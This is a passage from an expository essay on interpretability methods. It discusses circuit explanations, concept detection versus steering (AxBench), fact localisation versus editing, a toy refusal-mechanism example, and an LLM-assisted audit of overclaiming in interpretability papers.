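{A} fails do(A=0) for the reason given in the second section. Under do(A=1), the network always outputs 1, while {B} is unaffected and is wrong whenever X is 0. Together, these two queries rule out both {A} and {B}. Forcing A to 1 when X is 0 is equivalent to copying A's value from a run in which X is 1, so interchange interventions can separate these circuits too.

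The result doesn't depend on the rule that circuits ignore interventions on missing nodes. If we allowed {A} to accept a forced value for B, it would pass do(B=1), but it would still fail do(A=0).

**Adding queries to μ can shrink the set of exact explanations but cannot add to it.** An explanation is exact if it answers every query in μ correctly. An explanation that is exact for the expanded μ also answers all the original queries correctly, so it was already exact before the new ones were added.

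Adding a query never increases the number of exact explanations, but it can increase the number of best available ones. Suppose the only circuits allowed are {A} and {B}. With the single query do(A=0), {B} is exact and {A} is not. If we add do(B=0) with equal weight, both circuits have a risk of 0.15. Neither is then exact, and they tie for best, so the number of best explanations rises from one to two.

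An exact answer therefore carries over from one purpose to another if the first purpose's queries include the second's. {A, B} passed both the interventional tests and the undisturbed one, so we can also use it for description. {A} passed only the undisturbed test. It accurately describes the outputs, but someone who used it for control would wrongly expect disabling A to silence the network. When researchers have compared only undisturbed outputs, the paper recommends reporting every circuit that matches them, in this case by stating that either pathway is sufficient.

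The paper calls this situation overdetermination, because several pathways can each produce the behaviour, and its main remedy is to ask richer queries. It contrasts this with underspecification, where many surrogates fit the same data, as x1 and x2 did in the second section, and the main remedy is to restrict the class of surrogates. New inputs would also work in the x1 example, since the two surrogates give different outputs when the features differ.

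Real networks are harder because nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidates, and spare pathways may be active only in some contexts. The paper cites Méloux and colleagues (2025), who searched small models exhaustively and found many incompatible circuits even after requiring each to be faithful and minimal.

### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested the same methods for two purposes. Detection means telling from a model's activations whether a text contains a concept, and steering means getting the model to write about that concept. They used two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and drew 500 concepts for each layer from the feature descriptions of published sparse autoencoders.

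The methods that need labelled data used 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses that contained the concept, and the Gemma model wrote the others. A detector could therefore do well in training by recognising GPT-4o-mini's style. This shortcut is less useful in the detection test, because the test includes texts in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense.

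In the steering test, the model answered ten general instructions per concept while a method altered its activations. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A 0 on any rating makes the score 0, so a method can't succeed by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" regardless of the question. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

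The methods ranked differently on the two tests. Difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, was among the best methods for detection. For steering, prompting the model worked best, finetuning came second, and difference-in-means was not competitive with either. Part of the ranking was the same, since sparse autoencoders did worse than difference-in-means on both tests.

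The two tests differ in their inputs as well as in the type of query. Detection used finished texts, many of them written by another model, whereas steering affected Gemma's own answers to new instructions. This difference in inputs could explain part of the gap between the results.

Even with the same inputs, the best direction for reading a concept can be useless for changing it. Suppose c is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and n is 2 or −2 at random. A layer stores h = (c + n, n), and the next layer outputs the sum of the two numbers.

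| Direction | Best accuracy at detecting c | Change in output from adding the direction once |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 100% | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 75% | +1 |

The direction (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly because subtracting the second number removes the noise. Adding this direction raises the first number and lowers the second by the same amount, so their sum stays the same. The difference in means points along (1, 0), which detects the concept less well but changes the output more effectively. This example is not from *AxBench*, where difference-in-means was strong at detection.

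Good steering doesn't guarantee good detection either. The section on changing internals described an activation that was always 0 unless someone altered it. Altering it changed the output, but its unaltered value carried no information about the input.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar split among sparse autoencoder features. They distinguish input features, which respond to recognisable patterns in text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. Steering worked two to three times as well when they discarded features with low output scores, which made sparse autoencoders competitive with supervised methods.

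This may explain part of the autoencoders' poor results in *AxBench*. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so a feature with the right label may have little influence on the output. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also challenges the ranking. It argues, based on tests on two layers of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines on AxBench's ratings. The original result is therefore best read as a comparison of particular features chosen in a particular way, and doesn't establish how well autoencoders could steer.

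There is also evidence that an answer found for one purpose can hold for another. Braun found, as described earlier, that vectors which separate the activations well also steer more reliably. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to make the model write about it, and it was competitive on both tests. In the terms of the second section, its training includes both kinds of query in μ, so it does not rely on success on one carrying over to the other.

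Joshi and colleagues suggest that different purposes require us to identify concepts with different precision. Let c1 and c2 be two concepts in a model, such as gender and profession, and suppose a method recovers only the mixtures z1 = c1 + c2 and z2 = c1 − c2. A linear classifier can still detect c1, because c1 = (z1 + z2)/2. But an edit that increases z1 alone by 1 raises both c1 and c2 by 0.5. They propose that such mixtures are acceptable for classification, and mixtures of related concepts for steering, but that editing a particular piece of knowledge requires recovering each element separately. They leave open how much precision reliable steering or editing needs in practice.

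### Locating a fact and editing it

If localisation shows which layer stores a fact, we might expect that layer to be the best place to edit it. Meng and colleagues relied on this idea in 2022 when they introduced causal tracing (the noise-based version of activation patching described earlier) and ROME, a method that edits facts in the weights of middle MLP layers.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether causal tracing can guide the choice of which layer to edit, and found little evidence that it can. They edited facts at different layers and compared the success of each edit with the causal tracing result for that fact and layer. When the goal was to replace a fact with a new one, the tracing results did not help in choosing a layer. They also tried variants of the task, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. In one variant, the tracing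 results were related to edit success, but the choice of layer alone predicted success far better.

A simple example, not from their paper, shows how several locations can work equally well. Suppose a network answers questions about landmarks in three steps. The first recognises the landmark, the second looks up the property that the question asks for, and the third writes out the result. We want the network to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and we can edit any one of the steps:

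| Edit | Where is the Eiffel Tower? | Where is the Louvre? | What is the Eiffel Tower made of? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Paris | Paris | Iron |
| Step 1: treat the Eiffel Tower as the Colosseum | Rome | Paris | Stone |
| Step 2: change one entry in the lookup | Rome | Paris | Iron |
| Step 3: write "Rome" instead of "Paris" | Rome | Rome | Iron |

All three edits succeed on the first question, even though the network looks up the location in step 2. If success on that question is the only query in μ, knowing where the fact is stored doesn't help. That knowledge becomes useful once we add queries about side effects, because only the edit to step 2 leaves the other two answers unchanged.

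Localisation by patching can also mislead us about where the fact is. In a corrupted run, restoring the activation after any of the three steps might bring back "Paris", since the later steps depend only on what the earlier ones produced. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the general point that a large effect does not establish a component as "the locus" of a mechanism, since several components could have large effects. This holds even though the effect of restoring a component has a single correct value once we specify the intervention.

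Later work suggests that localisation can help with editing if it targets a mechanism more directly. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared edits to components located by different methods. Some methods mainly looked for components that preserve the output, while others looked for a mechanism with predictable intermediate steps, such as the lookup of a fact. Edits to the lookup components were more robust to changes in the question's format, were harder to undo with further training, and had fewer side effects.

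These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, because the two studies located facts differently and judged edits by different standards. A causal tracing peak doesn't identify the best layer for replacing an answer, but finding the lookup mechanism can still be worthwhile for someone who needs a precise, durable edit. Testing such an edit only on the original wording isn't enough, because Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that edits can fail when the question is paraphrased.

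### One refusal experiment, three claims

The same data can support a modest claim but not a stronger one. Joshi and colleagues' refusal example from the first section includes one question for each rung of the ladder.

To see what each answer supports, suppose a model has three relevant activations, h, k and j, and refuses when j is 0 and at least one of h and k is 1. A team tests it on four kinds of prompt. The last row of the table shows a jailbreak that appears after the tests.

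| Prompt | Share of tests | h, k, j | Undisturbed | h forced to 0 | h forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | 50% | 0, 0, 0 | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
| Harmful request | 30% | 1, 0, 0 | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| Harmful request with threats | 15% | 1, 1, 0 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful request in a story | 5% | 0, 0, 0 | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
| New jailbreak | 0% | 1, 0, 1 | Answers | Answers | Answers |

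The model refuses 45% of the test prompts. It refuses whenever h is 1 and never when h is 0, so h predicts refusal with 100% accuracy on these prompts. This doesn't show that h computes refusal, because a copy of h that no later layer reads would predict refusal just as well.

Forcing h to 0 lowers the refusal rate from 45% to 15%, which supports the claim that h affects refusal under the tested conditions. But h is not the only refusal mechanism, because k still produces refusals when a request contains threats. Forcing h to 1 makes the model refuse every test prompt, but this is a poor defence against jailbreaks because it fails on the new jailbreak and makes the model refuse harmless questions.

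For one request in a story, the team can correctly say that the model would have refused if h had been 1. This claim is on the highest rung, but it covers only that run, so it is narrower than the claim about the average refusal rate. Neither claim extends to the new jailbreak. A question on a higher rung is a different kind of question, and it may well apply to fewer cases.

Joshi and colleagues treat steering similarly. A vector that reliably makes a model refuse lets an engineer control refusal, but it doesn't show that the model has an internal variable for refusal. The vector may mix several concepts or act through a route that the model doesn't normally use. The existence of such a variable would be more plausible if the vector also worked on other kinds of prompt, affected little else, and combined predictably with other interventions.

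### How often do papers claim more than their methods show?

To estimate how common such mismatches are, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of neural networks. They gave each claim two ratings: the rung that the paper's method can reach, and the rung that its wording suggests. Linear probing counted as rung 1 and activation patching as rung 2. "Correlates with" counted as a rung 1 phrase, "causally affects" as rung 2, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as rung 3. The gap is the second rating minus the first, or 0 if the wording is more cautious than the method. One claim had no valid method rating, which left 185:

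| Gap | Claims | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% | The wording matches the method |
| One rung | 76 | 41.1% | Patching identifies "the circuit" |
| Two rungs | 23 | 12.4% | A probe shows that a model "encodes" something |

53.5% of the claims had a gap, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere in the papers (52.9%), which suggests that lack of space in abstracts isn't the cause. The rate averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied papers.

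A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main annotation. People defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples that guided the model, and arranged checks of 43 claims against the original papers. Of those claims, 84% needed no correction, and most errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared.

Seven language models from six developers, including Opus 4.5 again, then rated the same claims independently. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.66 on the method's rung and 0.56 on the wording's rung. The second figure fell below the threshold of 0.6 that they had set in advance. All seven models agreed on the wording's rung for only 34.4% of the claims.

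The headline figure depends heavily on the annotator. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% with DeepSeek V3 as annotator to 65.6% with Mistral Large. With Opus 4.5, it was 41.9% using a single fixed prompt and 53.5% in the main annotation, where the model had more tools and human oversight. These differences are wider than the confidence interval, which reflects only the choice of papers. The seven models may also share biases, because they were probably all trained on similar papers.

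A larger problem is that verbs such as "encodes" may be used by convention. Many researchers use "the model encodes sentiment" to mean that a probe can read sentiment from the activations, and "the circuit" may mean only the one they found. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this and stress that the figures measure how readers could misunderstand the wording, not whether the findings are reliable. When they reclassified 12 claims whose gap rested only on conventional phrases like these, the share of claims with a gap fell to 47.0%. Hedges also didn't affect the ratings, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes".

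The paper isn't entirely consistent about the convention. Its annotation rules put "encodes" on rung 3, but its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim, which is rung 1. Under the checklist, a probing result described with "encodes" would have no gap. If all 23 two-rung gaps were of this kind, at most 76 of the 185 claims (41%) would still have a gap.

"The circuit" also fits rung 3 awkwardly. In the two-node network, calling {A} "the circuit" is a mistake because {B} reproduces the undisturbed outputs equally well, and two interventional queries are enough to correct it. Joshi and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that confusing "a circuit" with "the circuit" is a failure to rule out alternatives, not a mismatch between rungs.

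The gap score also misses claims that go beyond the tested inputs. The claim "Forcing h to 1 causes refusal" uses rung 2 wording for a rung 2 experiment, so its gap would be 0, even though the new jailbreak makes it false.
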